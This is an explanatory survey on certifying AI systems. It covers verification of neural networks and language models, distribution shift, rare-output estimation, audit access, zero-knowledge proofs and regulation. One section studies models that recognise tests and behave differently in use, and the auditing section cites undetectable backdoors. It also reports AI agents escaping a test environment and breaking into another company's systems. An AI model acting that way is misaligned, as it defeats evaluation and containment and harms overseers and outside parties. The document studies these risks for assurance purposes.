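Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not describe a property that involved running one network twice. Anyone checking non-use or monotonicity had to build the joined network first. The new format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can refer to several networks or to several runs of the same one, so different tools can now receive the same two-run problem in the same form.

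One new benchmark tested monotonicity in the aircraft collision networks. Four tools found violations in all 50 problems, and a fifth found them in 47. Verifiers can therefore refute monotonicity in networks with about 13,000 parameters, but the benchmark did not test whether they can prove it, because every property was false. In another benchmark, which compared pairs of collision networks, α,β-CROWN produced 46 proofs and found four violations, while PyRAT produced 40 proofs. Both benchmarks were in a smaller, extended track, and most of the thirteen tools solved no problems in either.

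### Proofs about language models

If a language model must answer a loan application with the single token "approve" or "refuse", running it once gives the exact probability of each. So two runs are still enough to check local non-use, however large the model is.

Longer answers are harder to check. The tree search by Nazeri and colleagues proves a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, and a similar search can also prove an upper bound. Suppose it has found harmful answers with a total probability of 1 per cent and complete, harmless ones with a total of 70 per cent. The remaining 29 per cent could be either, so the true probability of harm is between 1 and 30 per cent. These bounds have no sampling error, but they narrow slowly. If the most likely token at each of 100 steps has a probability of 90 per cent, the answer they form has a probability of only about 1 in 38,000. Proving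 that harm is very unlikely would therefore require checking an enormous number of answers.

A proof that covers many prompts has to use the model's internal structure. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies CORA, one of the verifiers in the competition, to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether findings about where a model directs its attention on one input hold for all nearby inputs. It reports certified bounds for GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. Representing each attention score directly would have required about 590,000 terms, but a more efficient calculation took about a second per text.

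These bounds cover attention in only the first two of GPT-2's 12 layers, for five texts, so they do not prove anything about the model's answers. "Nearby" also refers to small numerical changes in the vectors that represent a text, and replacing "he" with "she" can change a vector much more than that.

Another approach is to limit how quickly a model's output can change as its input changes, as Dwork's definition of consistency does. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this works poorly for language models. The limit applies to distances between vectors, which may not match differences between texts. The bounds also multiply from layer to layer. If each of 12 layers can at most double a difference, the guarantee for the whole model allows it to grow 4,096-fold. A strict limit would keep this figure small but would also prevent the sharp switches of attention between positions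 that many tasks require.

### What would show that large models are within reach

A convincing result would be a proof that a complete language model in use satisfies a global, two-run property, which compares the model's outputs on every relevant pair of inputs. Suppose a model with billions of parameters scores job applications that have ten fields, each with 1,000 possible entries. The 10³⁰ possible applications are too many to test, but a sound verifier might prove that increasing an applicant's years of experience, with the other fields fixed, never lowers the score. This property, monotonicity, is a better test here than non-use of a field, because an employer could ensure non-use by deleting the field.

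The proof would have to cover all the model's layers and the rounded arithmetic on the employer's computers. The model would also have to rank applicants usefully, since one that gave everybody the same score would pass. A good first step would be to prove the same property for all 12 layers of a model the size of GPT-2. The competition results suggest that 124 million parameters alone are not an obstacle, but no entrant proved a property of an attention-based language model over such a large set of texts.

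## Does a certificate hold after deployment?

A proof about the employer's model would describe the model as it was when somebody checked it. Afterwards, different people may apply, similar people may fare differently, and the employer may update the model. A model that can recognise a test may also behave differently once the test is over. Each change affects proofs and sampled bounds differently:

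| What changes | Proof about the model's formula | Sampled bound on a rate |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Holds | Fails unless the change has a known limit |
| What happens to people with the same inputs | Holds | Holds for rates of decisions, fails for rates of outcomes |
| The model | Fails unless the design guarantees the property | Fails until somebody repeats the test |
| The model's behaviour after testing | Holds | Fails |

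A proof of bounded harm also depends on its world model, so it holds only while that model still allows for everything that can happen.

### When different people apply

The proof that the loan model ignores sex for debts up to 0.4 stays true whoever applies, but it can become less useful. If a recession pushes most applicants' debts above 0.4, the proof will cover few of them.

A sampled rate applies only to the population the sample came from. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) states this limitation of its own guarantee. To extend a rate to new applicants, the bank needs a limit on how much the population has changed. Suppose the bank has certified that changing *a* alters the decision for at most 2 per cent of applicants, and suppose the new population is within 3 percentage points of the old one in total variation. The probability of any event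 then differs by at most 3 points between the two populations, so the rate among new applicants is at most 5 per cent.

Total variation can exaggerate small changes. If everybody's debt rises by 0.001, the old and new populations may have no exact case in common, and the distance between them is then 100 points. An alternative is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that people would have to move to turn one population into the other. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, use it in the bound

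average loss after the shift ≤ average loss before + ρL,

where ρ is the distance and L is the most that the loss can change per unit of movement. For the loan model, let an applicant's loss be the gap between their scores with a = 0 and a = 1. This gap never changes by more than the debt does, so L = 1. If the average gap was at most 0.02 and the population has moved by at most 0.03, the average gap is now at most 0.05.

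This correction doesn't work directly for decisions, because they jump at the cutoff and therefore have no finite L. If many applicants score just below 0.2, a tiny change in their debts could alter many decisions.

Similar methods exist for group fairness. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) proves an upper limit on how much gaps between groups can grow when the shift stays within a known bound. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) bounds a model's loss over all nearby populations that meet a fairness condition. If the training data are far from fair, there may be no such population close enough, and the method then gives no certificate.

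### When the same inputs lead to different outcomes

Suppose interest rates rise and people who would once have repaid their loans now default, though their applications look the same as before. Certificates of non-use and monotonicity still hold because they don't involve repayment, but a certified limit on defaults may not. Gokavarapu and colleagues use a formula that assumes this kind of change does not happen. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) includes a separate term for it, but nobody can estimate that term without outcomes from the new period.

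In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of change in systems that answer when they seem reliable enough and otherwise abstain, for example by passing the case to a person. The target was for at least 90 per cent of answers to be correct. In one test, the system had to recognise what users were asking for. When requests outside its scope rose to 30 per cent of the total, the accuracy of its answers fell to 75.3 per cent. Correcting for the exact new mix of requests restored accuracy to 93.5 per cent, but the system then answered only 45.5 per cent of requests.

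When the correct answers changed but the inputs did not, comparing old and new inputs did not help. After a 5 per cent shift of this kind, recalibrating with newly labelled data restored accuracy to 91.3 per cent but roughly halved the share of requests the system answered. After a 10 per cent shift, the recalibrated system answered no requests.

### When the model changes

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on new data, changes its parameters, so a proof about the old parameters no longer applies. Properties guaranteed by the model's design still hold. For example, a model that never receives an attribute still doesn't use it after fine-tuning. *Correct-By-Construction* describes a training method that preserves a fairness guarantee at every step, so further training with that method would keep the guarantee.

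For other models, a verifier may be able to compare the old and new versions. Tools such as *ReluDiff* bound how far two similar networks' outputs can differ on the same input. Suppose the old loan model was certified to give similar applicants scores that differ by at most 0.03, and an update changes no score by more than 0.01. Each score can move by 0.01, so the new limit is 0.05. Exact non-use doesn't carry over this way, because a tiny change can move an applicant across the cutoff for one value of *a* and not the other. Monotonicity doesn't either, because a small change can make a flat part of the score slope the wrong way.

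Repeating a statistical test is often easier. The bank can run the new version on its old sample, provided nobody used it to choose or train the update. But every test adds a chance of error, so to be 95 per cent confident in the results of fifty tests together, the bank could require 99.9 per cent confidence in each. Certifying a failure rate below 0.1 per cent would then take about 6,900 cases without a failure instead of 3,000.

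A system can also change while its model stays the same. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes an imaginary support chatbot for a company's employees. A user writes that they feel overwhelmed. One component adds their recent messages about deadlines, another classifies the case as a crisis, and the system eventually files a formal report. Testing the language model alone would not reveal this outcome, and replacing the crisis classifier could change it without altering the language model.

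### Failures too rare to test for

Some failure rates are too low to establish by testing, even if nothing changes. Suppose an aircraft's control software must fail at most once per billion hours. By the rule for samples without failures, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years on one machine. With 10,000 machines running at once, it would still take 34 years.

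*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines the ways engineers had proposed to get around this. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after one fix and on 0.08 per cent after six. If that trend continued, reaching a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight would take 23 fixes, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

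Another proposal is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together in only about three runs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli show that confirming independence at very low failure rates would take as much testing as measuring those rates directly.

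They accept that testing can work for a system that runs rarely in use but quickly in a test. The loan model is such a system. A computer could quickly compare its decisions for both values of *a* on billions of applications, but nobody can speed up a test of whether borrowers repay.

### Estimating rare outputs

Rare failures matter for language models because people use these models so often. A model that receives a million queries a day and answers one in a million harmfully will give one harmful answer a day on average. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that ordinary sampling can hardly distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

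Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives 100 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to give each of them. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/10,000, so the original model's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer is (100/10,000)/500, or 1 in 50,000.

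The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method may still miss kinds of harm that the altered model rarely produces. An estimate for one prompt can also be a poor guide to others, since harmless rewording sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude.

Another method breaks a rare event into more likely steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion might consist of nine steps that each have a one in ten chance, given the steps before. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested this on models with one to four layers, using outputs whose true probabilities were known from more than four billion samples. Older methods that searched for suitable texts often estimated zero for the rarest outputs, and another older method tended to overestimate.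 The new method was less biased, but its errors varied more between outputs. It relies on an approximate description of the model's internal activity, and some of its worst underestimates occurred where that description was wrong about extreme cases.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. They estimate each query's probability of producing the harmful behaviour and look at how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. They assume that if this highest probability is 10⁻ᵏ, k shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Then k falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds, and should reach about 1.8 at 100,000 queries, a probability of about 1.7 per cent.

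Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sizes tested, 72 per cent were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, which fails if attackers adapt. They tested it on sets up to a thousand times larger than the original, whereas deployed models receive billions of queries.

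These methods can give early warning of a problem, but none of them gives a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of harm.

### When a model can recognise a test

A sampled bound assumes that the model treats a test case as it would treat the same case in use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, examines what happens if it doesn't. The theorem has three assumptions:

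- Testers observe the model's behaviour in a finite set of situations.
- The model can respond to cues that are related to whether it is being tested.
- Two possible models behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere.

Both models then produce any given set of test results with the same probability, so no analysis of those results can tell them apart. Passing the test shows that a model complies when tested, but some models that do so may behave badly in use.

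The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, which could hold even without any cues because a finite test always leaves some situations out. Random sampling normally solves this by bounding how often the model can fail in untested situations. If the model can distinguish tests from real use, the test cases are no longer a random sample of real use, and adding more such cases does not help.

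A simulation by Santos-Grueiro shows how test results can fail to predict behaviour after deployment. An agent had to cross a grid without stepping in lava, and blue guardrails surrounded the bridge in every test. One version's policy was to avoid the lava in every layout, while the other took a risky shortcut when it saw few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In simulated deployment, where half the layouts had no guardrails, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.4 per cent.

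Santos-Grueiro also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to output "refuse" when its instructions indicated a test and "comply" when they indicated real use. After training on about 1,500 examples, it did this perfectly on new prompts with the original instructions. With 2,880 reworded instructions, it gave the intended label only 15.9 per cent of the time, and about two-thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. The model had learned to recognise particular wording rather than tests in general. The experiment shows that a model can easily be trained to switch its output in this way, but not that ordinary training produces this behaviour.

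Other evidence suggests that the second assumption is realistic. Santos-Grueiro cites research in which models adapted their behaviour to assessments, and AI developers have reported models saying during tests that they were probably being tested. A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way after deployment, so measuring recognition alone does not show how far the test results are wrong.

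More realistic tests reduce the problem. Santos-Grueiro proves that the less information the cues carry, the less a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use. Suppose half of a set of cases are tests and half are real use, and the best possible guesser, seeing everything the model sees, could tell them apart with 55 per cent accuracy. The rate of any behaviour can then differ between the two by at most 10 percentage points. A model that gave harmful answers in 0.1 per cent of tests could therefore still give them in up to 10.1 per cent of cases in use. Reducing the possible difference to 0.1 points would require tests realistic enough to limit the best guesser to 50.05 per cent accuracy.

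Evidence from inside the model could help distinguish models that behave identically in tests. Researchers could compare a model's internal activity with and without a cue and look for a computation that switches its behaviour. This works only if the models compute their answers differently and researchers can recognise what the difference means. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current tools can do this reliably. A proof that covers every input avoids the problem because it covers inputs both with and without the cue.

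### Monitoring instead of a lasting certificate

Monitoring a deployed system addresses some of these problems. If the bank randomly selects past decisions for review, the cases come from real use, and the model had no information at the time about which ones would be selected. Monitoring also reveals changes in the population and in outcomes. Jones and colleagues suggest updating their forecasts as real queries arrive.

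For some properties, monitoring can prevent the harm. The filter that runs the loan model with both values of *a*, for example, catches a violation before the applicant receives a decision. But when the property is a limit on defaults, the bank learns of each default only after making the loan. Detecting a change in a rate also takes many cases. The bank needs the outcomes of about 2,000 loans to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the default rate from 2 to 3 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

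Priye and colleagues found that monitoring was slow. When the correct answers changed for reasons not visible in the inputs, 2,000 checks detected a 2.5 per cent shift only 11.3 per cent of the time. Recertifying the system may also take much more data if its error rate has moved closer to the limit. With a limit of 10 per cent and fifty groups to certify, they calculate that to have an 80 per cent chance of certifying each group, an evaluator needs 450 cases per group if the true error rate is 5 per cent, but 13,407 if it is 9 per cent.

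A clean record is more valuable when there is already good reason to think the system has no serious faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent confident that a program has no such faults, and it has handled 10,000 cases without failing. It then has at least a 97 per cent chance of handling the next 10,000 without failing, whatever failure rate a faulty version would have. The record alone would let them state, with 95 per cent confidence, only that this chance is at least 5 per cent. The calculation assumes that future cases resemble past ones and that nobody changes the program.

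An operator can measure how well monitoring works for a particular system. The bank could run past applications through copies of its loan model with deliberate faults and count the wrongful refusals before its monitor raised an alarm. If the count were usually 20, and staff could find and reverse all of them, monitoring might be an acceptable substitute for a lasting certificate. It would not be enough for a system whose first failure could kill somebody, because even an immediate alarm would follow the failure.

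## Can outsiders check a certificate, and what does the law accept?

So far, the bank has mostly checked its loan model itself. A rejected applicant has little reason to trust the result, since the bank wants its model to pass. But the bank may not want to publish the model, because competitors could copy it and fraudsters could work out what to write on their applications. The access that the bank allows or the law requires therefore limits what an outsider can establish.

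### What auditors can learn from different kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare access to a system's outputs, to its internal workings and to the records of its development:

| Access | What an auditor can do | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Find violations and estimate rates from random samples | How the model treats inputs nobody tried |
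| Weights | Run a verifier, search for failures more efficiently, retrain the model to expose hidden abilities | Which data and decisions produced the behaviour |
| Development record | Trace faults to the data, see which shortcuts the developers took | Whether the model in use behaves as the record suggests |

An auditor who can only query the loan model could refute non-use but would need the model's formula to prove it. The development record helps auditors decide what to test for. For example, if an unrepresentative group labelled the training data, auditors can test the model for that group's biases.

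For the most capable models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also lists access to a version with minimal safety measures. Auditors cannot tell from a model's refusal to answer a dangerous question whether it could answer it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least query access, because a system's answers are direct evidence of its behavior. Queries are sometimes enough, as in *Computation, not weight access* (2026), where a language model with a calculator used only queries to audit clinical prediction networks. It found and measured patterns that the researchers had planted, but it reported accidental quirks of training just as faithfully, so somebody still had to judge which findings mattered.

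Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much each resource helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how many queries these auditors could make, how large they were and how much of the audited model they could see. The most useful resource depended on the task:

- To estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions, more queries reduced the error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the auditor was large enough. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.
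- To detect a developer who reported the model's response to a different input, auditors who saw only the decisions did no better than chance. Seeing the raw score and the hidden layers raised the chance of ranking a false response above an honest one from 50 to about 69 per cent on average.
- To detect lies by language models, auditors with 100 examples and one hidden layer did slightly better than auditors with 3,000 examples and no hidden layers.

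The first result makes sense because a gap in predictions is a property of the outputs. The third needs a caveat, because auditors with full access and all the data ranked a lie above an honest reply 99 per cent of the time for the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 67 per cent of the time for new kinds. More access sometimes made them worse at ranking new kinds, perhaps because they learned details specific to the training examples.

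The number of queries needed to measure a gap between groups also depends on what the auditor knows about the model. With random sampling, reducing the error from 5 percentage points to 0.5 takes 100 times as many queries. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, point out that an auditor who knows the model is a simple linear formula can choose queries that reveal the formula. For some populations, the number of queries then grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error, so the same reduction in error takes less than twice as many queries.

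Even after a well-designed audit, a company can change its model while keeping the answers the auditor saw. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) prove in *Fairness Auditing* that larger audits restrict such changes but do not rule them out. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that somebody can plant behaviour in a model that no efficient test will find, in some cases even when the tester has the weights and training data.

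The company being audited often decides how much access auditors get. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

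### Proving something about a secret model

Cryptography offers a way to check a model without seeing it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the loan model, the process has three steps:

1. The bank commits to its weights. It combines them with a random number to compute a short code, called a commitment, and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the bank cannot later produce different weights that match it.
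2. The bank proves that the weights behind the commitment have the property, such as non-use for debts up to 0.4.
3. For each applicant, the bank proves that the model behind the same commitment produced the decision. This prevents it from passing the audit with one model and using another.

A classic method by Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson can prove a fact about hidden numbers without revealing anything else about them. The bank and the auditor first translate the statement into a puzzle about a diagram of dots joined by lines. To solve it, each dot must be given one of three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. The translation guarantees that the puzzle has a solution only if the statement is true, and that anyone who knows suitable weights can find a solution.

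The bank then randomly swaps the three colours around, commits to the colour of each dot separately, and lets the auditor choose one line. It reveals the colours of the two dots on that line, which must differ. They repeat this many times with a new random swap each time, so the auditor sees only two different random colours in each round. If the statement is false, at least one line joins two dots of the same colour. With 1,000 lines, the auditor has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching the bank in each round, and after 20,000 rounds the bank's chance of escaping detection is at most about 2 in a billion. Modern systems replace the puzzle with algebra and are far more efficient.

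### From tiny networks to millions of parameters

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gives each customer a personal certificate. The certificate states a distance ε and guarantees that anyone whose non-sensitive inputs lie within ε of the customer's would get the same decision, whatever their sensitive attributes.

In the loan model, an applicant with income 0.8 and debt 0.3 is about 0.21 away from the nearest refused applicants if a = 0, measured in a straight line on a graph of income against debt. If a = 1, the nearest are about 0.18 away, near income 0.72 and debt 0.46. The certificate uses the smaller distance, so ε is about 0.18. FairProof may report a lower ε that is easier to prove, which makes the certificate weaker but still true.

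FairProof searches the regions in which each ReLU stays either on or off, and there can be exponentially many. Its largest test networks had hidden layers of 8 and 2 units. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) handles much larger networks with PANDA, a system that uses the bounding method CROWN.

PANDA is faster because checking a bound is easier than finding one. The model's owner runs CROWN as usual, commits to every intermediate bound, and then proves only that each bound is valid. For a ReLU, this includes showing that the upper bounding line meets the ReLU's graph at both ends of the input range.

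For group fairness, *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound on the gap between two groups' average predictions, using only the model's weights and summary statistics about the population.

| System | What it certifies | Largest network tested | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Same decision near one customer | Hidden layers of 8 and 2 units | 1.2 minutes on average for German credit data | Seconds |
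| FairZK | Bound on a gap between groups | 47 million parameters | 5.7 minutes | 16 seconds |
| PANDA | Same classification near one input | 2.9 million parameters | 4 to 6 minutes | 10 to 14 seconds |

The bounds that Zhang and colleagues report for their FairZK models provide no useful guarantee, because every one is greater than 1 and a gap between two average predictions can never exceed 1. For one network trained on the Adult Census data, the proof is correct, but the proved bound was 54.79 and the actual gap was 0.007.

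Zhang and colleagues suggest using the bound as a score and comparing it with the scores of public models. Within each dataset, their fairer networks had lower scores. But one network with a gap of 0.249 scored 173, while another, trained on different data, had a gap of 0.014 and scored 301, so a regulator could not set one pass mark for both datasets.

The alternative is to prove the model's actual decisions on thousands of cases and compare the groups, which gives a meaningful figure but takes much longer. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that a method needing about 7,600 cases would take 115 days for a network with 42.5 million parameters. They also describe earlier work in which proving a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters takes about 15 minutes on graphics processors.

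Each PANDA certificate covers only inputs close to one particular input. It also applies to a version of the network with rounded numbers. Tests found only small differences between this version and the original, but no proof covers those differences. For simplicity, the researchers timed the system using versions of the cryptographic tools that do not fully hide the model. They estimate that fully hiding it would lengthen the proving time by a small constant factor.

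Even a proof that leaks nothing else reveals the claim it proves. Each FairProof certificate gives a customer a rough measure of how far they are from a different decision. A competitor who collected enough certificates could learn a good deal about where the cutoff lies.

Sometimes the customer's data must stay secret too. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for the owner of a model and the owner of the data to compute CROWN's bounds together, so that each learns only the result. The computation took between 0.1 and 200 seconds. The guarantee assumes that both sides follow the procedure, which a company under investigation might not do.

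### What cryptography leaves unproved

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct, but the calculation may use unsuitable data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined schemes that certify a model's accuracy or fairness on a set of test cases. If the company knows the test cases in advance, it can prepare a model that passes on them and fails elsewhere. In one experiment, a model passed a test that required 99 per cent accuracy but was right less than 30 per cent of the time on new cases from the same population. Six of nine published schemes were at least partly vulnerable.

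The remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test cases that are independent of the model and its training data. Cryptography prevents the company from changing the model after seeing the cases, and ordinary statistics limits how far the result can differ from the true rate. An auditor who reveals the cases during the audit needs new ones for the next company.

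Proofs about training have a similar limit. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes a way to prove that a secret model came from running a stated training procedure on a secret dataset. Such a proof could confirm part of a development record, for instance that the bank trained its model on the dataset it committed to, but it would not show that the dataset was fair or that its entries were true.

Some claims also depend on a person's judgement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that uses confidential medical records to declare an employee fit to work at heights. The employer wants to know that a physician would agree, but should not see the records. The paper proves that no zero-knowledge method works for every claim that relies on answers from an outside source. In the hard cases, the employer can detect an invented answer only by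 asking the source the same question, which contains the confidential data.

The physician can solve this problem by digitally signing each answer. The proof can then show that a genuine signature exists without revealing what the physician read. The employer has to trust the physician to sign only honest answers and to keep the signing key safe. A certificate that a chatbot's secret conversations contain no bias would need a similar trusted signer, because somebody has to judge what counts as bias.

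### What current rules ask for

Laws and standards differ in what evidence they ask for and who examines it:

| Rule | Evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for lending and hiring | Documentation, including test results | The provider, with possible inspection by authorities later |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Proof of robustness | Whoever a contract or regulator names |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Statistics on selection rates | An independent auditor |
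| European aviation guidance | Documentation and statistics, with proof as an option | The aviation authority |

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants as high-risk. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For lending and hiring, Article 43 lets providers do this check themselves. For some systems that identify people from physical features such as their faces, a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products, must do the check unless the provider has fully applied the relevant official standards.

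The provider must examine its data for possible biases and test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand. The Act does not set the thresholds or require a proof of any property. A provider could include a proof of non-use in its technical documentation, but would still have to show that it met the other requirements.

Authorities that inspect a high-risk system can see its documentation, training data and test data. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. A notified body must meet a similar condition before it can examine a trained model's parameters. These conditions protect trade secrets, but they make proof a last resort, because a verifier needs the parameters from the start.

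The applicant has fewer rights than the authorities. If a high-risk system's decision significantly affects them, they can ask the bank to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not entitle them to a certificate like FairProof's, which they could check themselves.

Most of the Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. One reason was that the harmonised standards were late. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The standards could therefore determine in practice which tests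 are enough and, less visibly, which of several conflicting fairness measures a provider has to report.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, describes how to choose and use formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust to small changes in its input. Much of the method would also apply to proving consistency, but the standard is voluntary and does not define who counts as similar to whom.

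### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially help employers choose whom to hire or promote. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

The auditor calculates the share of people selected in each category of sex and of race or ethnicity, and in each combination of these, then divides each share by the highest one to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. This is below the 0.8 threshold of the "four-fifths rule", an American federal guideline. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low figure and still comply.

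The law also does not require a margin of error, so the published figure comes with no statistical guarantee. With only 100 people in each group, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of 0.75 runs from about 0.5 to 1.1.

Few employers seem to have published anything. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer can decide that its tool does not substantially affect its decisions and is therefore exempt, so an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or is ignoring the law.

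Enforcement has not resolved this. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation has much stricter outside checks, because an aircraft cannot fly commercially without an authority's approval. But its software rules are designed for programs written by people. Engineers must be able to trace each part of the code to a requirement, and an individual weight in a neural network doesn't correspond to any requirement. Delseny and colleagues analyzed such problems only for models that finish training before anyone uses them.

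The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA asks applicants to document how they collected their data and trained the model, give numerical bounds on how well the model's performance carries over to new cases, and show that its behaviour is stable. Formal methods are one way to provide some of this evidence. The guidance is not binding, and EUROCAE is still developing the standard that would turn these requests into an agreed procedure.

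EASA has also explored proof directly, in a 2023 project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace that applied formal methods to a network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last. The properties considered included stability and monotonicity, which here means that more damage should never lengthen the predicted life. By contrast, a bank in the EU can start using a loan model without any authority asking for such a proof.
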